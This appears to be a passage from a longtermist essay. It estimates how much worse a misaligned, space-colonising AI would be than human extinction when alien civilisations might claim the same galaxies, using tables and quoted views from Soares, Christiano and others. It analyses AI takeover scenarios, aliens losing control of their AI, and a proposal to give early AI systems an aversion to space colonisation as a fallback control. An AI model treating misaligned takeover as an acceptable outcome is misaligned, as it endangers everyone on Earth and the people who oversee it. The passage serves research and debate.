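Under causal decision theory, most of what we could affect lies in the sparse universe, where nobody would replace us. Under evidential decision theory, the copies make the crowded universe matter a hundred times as much. Riché's results follow the same pattern. Leaving out the copies, he puts the share recovered at no more than 50 per cent using Cook's model and 1 per cent using Finnveden's.

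A causal decision theorist who accepts SIA would also get 82 per cent, because SIA makes the crowded universe a hundred times as probable as the sparse one. So the argument requires either SIA or evidential decision theory, but using both would count the copies twice.

Riché suggests that people who can't decide between the two decision theories should act mostly on the evidential one, because far more is at stake if it is correct. This is a weak reason, because the same reasoning could favour any theory that implied large enough stakes, however poor the other arguments for it were.

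He also considers whether Earth could produce a replacement for us. The planet should stay habitable for another one or two billion years, so a different species might develop technology and reach many of the same galaxies after a delay. This would raise the share recovered even if we were alone in the universe. A replacement is more plausible after a plague that killed only humans than after a disaster that killed all animals. But a billion years may not be enough if the last step to human intelligence was a hard one.

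Delay also wastes energy, because stars burn out in the meantime. Riché guesses that this might reduce the 84 per cent to about 79. The loss would be smaller if advanced civilisations get most of their energy from something other than stars.

### How much worse an expanding AI would be

Suppose our descendants would use our share of the galaxies well, and count the value of that as 1. Let a be the value of aliens using the same galaxies. If we die out and others take 70 per cent of the share, the loss is 1 − 0.7a. If a misaligned AI takes all of it and produces nothing of value, the loss is 1. The AI is therefore worse than extinction by a factor of

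1 / (1 − 0.7a)

If aliens' use of the galaxies is as good as ours, the factor is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A commenter on *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* reached roughly the same answer using Finnveden's figures.

But some of the aliens will have lost control of their own AI. Suppose that a share f of alien expanders are misaligned AIs whose use of the galaxies is worthless, and that the rest do as well as we would. Then a = 1 − f. This calculation from Finnveden's and Riché's figures shows how many times worse an expanding AI would be than extinction:

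| Share of alien expanders that are misaligned | Others take 64% of our share | Others take 70% | Others take 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| One-third | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Half | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.09 |

If nearly every civilisation loses control of its AI, leaving the galaxies to others is hardly better than letting our own AI take them. The difference is large only if most alien civilisations keep control of theirs. This argument should therefore matter little to someone who thinks we will almost certainly lose control of our AI and sees no reason why aliens should do better.

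The factor becomes very large when others would take nearly everything and use it as well as we would. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill as saying that one could reasonably put a 90 per cent chance on another technological species evolving on Earth after us, and another 90 per cent on aliens settling the places we would have settled. If these are independent, there is only a 1 per cent chance that nobody replaces us, and an expanding AI is 100 times as bad as extinction. But if the replacements would use what they take only 90 per cent as well as we would, the factor falls to about 9.

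An AI catastrophe also need not produce an expander. An AI that killed everyone but stayed on Earth would leave the galaxies free for aliens, just as a deadly enough plague would. If half of all AI catastrophes ended this way, and alien use of the galaxies were as good as ours, the average AI catastrophe would be about 2.2 times as bad as extinction by other means, instead of 3.3 times.

An expanding AI might do something worse than make paperclips, such as create vast numbers of suffering minds. The loss would then be greater than 1, and the factor would rise. The factor would fall if what the AI made had some value.

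### Whether aliens would control their AI

Nate Soares guesses that about a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He gives this estimate in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), an essay that Rob Bensinger expanded from Soares's draft and their conversations. Soares says he has little argument for it beyond a general sense that the problem is "hard but not that hard". He also supposes that many species are cleverer than we are or better at working together. A species with a hive mind, for instance, might have no rival groups racing to build AI first. He would have guessed a lower failure rate if humanity, the only example we have, were doing better.

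In the table, a failure rate of one-third gives a factor of 1.9 if aliens who succeed would use the galaxies as well as we would. Soares expects that an alien species with an aligned AI would probably do better than leave the galaxies empty, but he suspects the result would be worth orders of magnitude less than what humans could achieve even without superintelligence. He thinks humans with an aligned superintelligence would do far better still. If alien use is worth a hundredth of ours, an expanding AI is only 0.7 per cent worse than extinction. Soares is pessimistic about our chances with AI, but on his estimates this argument adds almost no reason to fear it more than a plague.

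He has a low opinion of alien futures partly because he doubts that aliens would be conscious. He suspects that our inner experience is an accident of how our brains evolved, and that other intelligent species may not share it. He thinks there is about a one in four chance that this picture of consciousness is badly wrong. If it isn't, he puts the chance that many advanced alien species are conscious at between a quarter and a third. Someone who thinks that any creature able to build a spacecraft is probably conscious should value alien futures much more highly.

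### What aliens would want

An aligned alien AI would serve its makers' values, which might be very different from ours. Evolution may have produced some overlap, though. Humans enjoy play and learning because these helped our ancestors survive, and the same pressures may have acted on other planets. Soares agrees with Bostrom that evolved aliens would probably have more in common with us than a misaligned AI would. But overlap can also make things worse, because a creature that understands suffering might cause it on purpose, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no interest in doing so.

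*Longtermist implications* quotes Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, as pointing out that humans are unusually compassionate compared with other animals. A random species in our place would therefore probably care less about others. Bonobos might have done better than us, and chimpanzees much worse. One reply is that settling space requires cooperation, so the most violent species would never leave their planet. Tomasik answers that a harsh government, or strong loyalty within one group, could keep the peace without any concern for outsiders.

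He doesn't conclude that human expansion would be safer, because our descendants might create minds similar to ours, which could suffer in ways we would recognise. Minds created by aliens might contain less of what we count as suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that we have only one species to judge from, and our record is mixed. People have extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and partly to animals, but factory farming has grown enormously.

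If aliens did as much harm with the galaxies as we would do good, a would be −1. Extinction would then mean a loss of 1.7, while an expanding AI that made paperclips would mean a loss of only 1, because it would keep the aliens out. Someone who expects everyone, including humans, to do harm might still favour human expansion as a way to displace something worse.

Riché offers a general reason to set *a* near 1. He argues in *The Convergent Path to the Stars* that we know very little about how a civilisation's origins affect what it does millions of years later, so without evidence that humanity is strongly abnormal, we should assume that its descendants and those of aliens would produce about the same value. He also suggests that the conditions for becoming an expander may be so demanding that only similar species meet them.

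We are judging both civilisations by human values, which humans are more likely than aliens to pass on, so this argument is less convincing than it would be to an outsider with a neutral standard. The human advantage may be small if there are moral facts that any wise species would discover. If there are no such facts, a could be well below 1 even if humanity is a typical species.

Bensinger argues that humans differ less in their deepest values than they appear to. He expects that what he would want after knowing more and thinking longer matches what humanity as a whole would want under the same conditions. This is because he would choose to take everyone else's wishes into account, and the universe contains more than enough to satisfy his selfish desires many times over. An alien who cared only about its own kind would not reason this way, but one who cared about strangers might, and then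 its share of the galaxies could be valuable to us.

Some people would leave room for alien values they don't share. One commenter on *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* appeals to evidential cooperation between civilisations that can never meet. On this view, we should be especially careful not to release an AI that takes galaxies from others, because similar reasoners elsewhere might then be as careful with galaxies that people like us could use.

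### Could a misaligned AI be a worthy successor?

The factor of 3.3 is based on the assumption that a misaligned AI does nothing worthwhile. Paul Christiano thinks this depends on the AI. He calls an AI a good successor if handing it control of the universe would be better than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI.

Christiano's main example is deliberately impractical. We would simulate the evolution of life until an intelligent species appeared, then let that species out and give it control. If we think an alien civilisation could make good use of the galaxies, he sees little reason to expect worse from one that evolved inside a computer. We could also watch how simulated species behaved before releasing any, and choose one that would have done the same for others.

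An AI that companies train to perform tasks has a very different history. Christiano warns that it could just as easily be like a corporation that spreads through space maximising some descendant of profit as like a child who grows up to have interesting projects of its own. He adds that people may find it hard to judge whether an AI's goals have any value, because developers will be able to make it seem sympathetic either way.

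When pressed for a number, he guessed that research into good successors might recover 25 per cent of the value we would lose by building an unaligned AI, but said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. He still strongly prefers an aligned AI, because it would let people keep thinking about what they want before doing anything irreversible. Soares is much more pessimistic. He thinks that if we build a misaligned superintelligence, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the future will contain little or no conscious experience.

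### What people might do differently

*Longtermist implications* proposes that people who mainly want to improve the distant future change their target. They now try to raise the chance that humanity expands with an aligned AI. If others would take our share of the galaxies anyway and use it about as well as we would, it matters less whether anything from Earth expands and more that anything that does expand is aligned.

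Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that humans expand and stay in control, a 30 per cent chance that a misaligned AI expands, and a 40 per cent chance that nothing does. If something expands, the chance that it is aligned is then 50 per cent. Protection against plagues and nuclear war might halve the chance that nothing expands. If the gain were split equally, the chance of each kind of expansion would rise to 40 per cent, and the chance that an expander is aligned would still be 50 per cent. If we could instead stop half of the misaligned AIs from expanding, the chance of human expansion would stay at 30 per cent, but the chance that an expander is aligned would rise to two-thirds.

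Riché therefore suggests giving early AI systems an active desire not to colonise space, as a "Plan B" for AI safety. If people later became confident that an AI would accept correction, they could remove that desire. If they lost control first, the AI might kill everyone on Earth but leave the galaxies to others.

It isn't clear that anyone could do this. Developers who can't give an AI the goals they want might also fail to give it a lasting dislike of space travel, and that dislike would have to outweigh the reasons that almost any AI has to launch probes. But one narrow restriction may be easier to instil than the whole of human values, and it could work even if the AI's other goals were badly wrong.

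Riché's target is also only an approximation, because it ignores the loss from extinction. By Finnveden's figures, 30 per cent of the space we would have been first to reach would stay empty without us.

By the same arithmetic, the galaxies could on average be better used without us, but only if aliens were much better than humans at controlling their AI or made better use of what they took. Let c be the chance that humanity stays in control if something from Earth expands. Our share is worth c on average if that expansion happens and 0.7a if we die out first, so it would be better used without us only if c is less than 0.7a. If alien values are as good as ours and aliens fail as often as we do, a equals c, and 0.7c is less than c. Nobody has evidence that aliens do better, so this does not justify letting humanity die out, even before counting the eight billion people it would kill.

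### Objections to the whole approach

We may have no rivals. Toby Ord, in a reply that *Longtermist implications* quotes, says he thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we could affect. Suppose that the chance of this is 60 per cent, and that otherwise Finnveden's averages apply. If we are alone, all of the territory within our reach is at stake, compared with 5 per cent of it if we have rivals. The expected amount at stake is

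0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62

and others would recover only 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.014 of it, or about 2 per cent. An expanding AI would then be only about 2 per cent worse than extinction, however good the aliens were. SIA and evidential decision theory avoid this result by giving crowded universes much more weight, so someone who rejects both has little reason to change priorities.

Expansion between galaxies may also be impossible. Finnveden mostly excludes this possibility by assuming that at least one civilisation in 10,000 expands. He argues that if nobody can reach other galaxies, it doesn't matter for our plans who would have claimed them. That is reasonable for choosing between plans for distant galaxies, but not for deciding how much attention to give those galaxies.

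The calculations also treat two galaxies as twice as good as one, but many people don't value the future that way. Someone who thinks a thousand flourishing galaxies are barely better than ten could be content with the 95 per cent of galaxies that others would take whatever happens on Earth, if the aliens there lived well. Someone who cares about the survival of humanity in particular would take no comfort from alien settlers. For someone who cares only about people alive today, extinction by plague and extinction by AI are equally bad.

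Even if the argument is entirely right, its effect on priorities is limited. In a discussion of his posts, Riché agreed that it would reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most. With his estimate of 84 per cent and equally good aliens, the reduction is about sixfold. Differences in how likely the dangers are, and in how much anyone can do about them, could easily be larger. If the same money could lower the chance of extinction by plague four times as much as the chance of an expanding AI, it would do more good spent on plagues, even if preventing the AI is 3.3 times as valuable.
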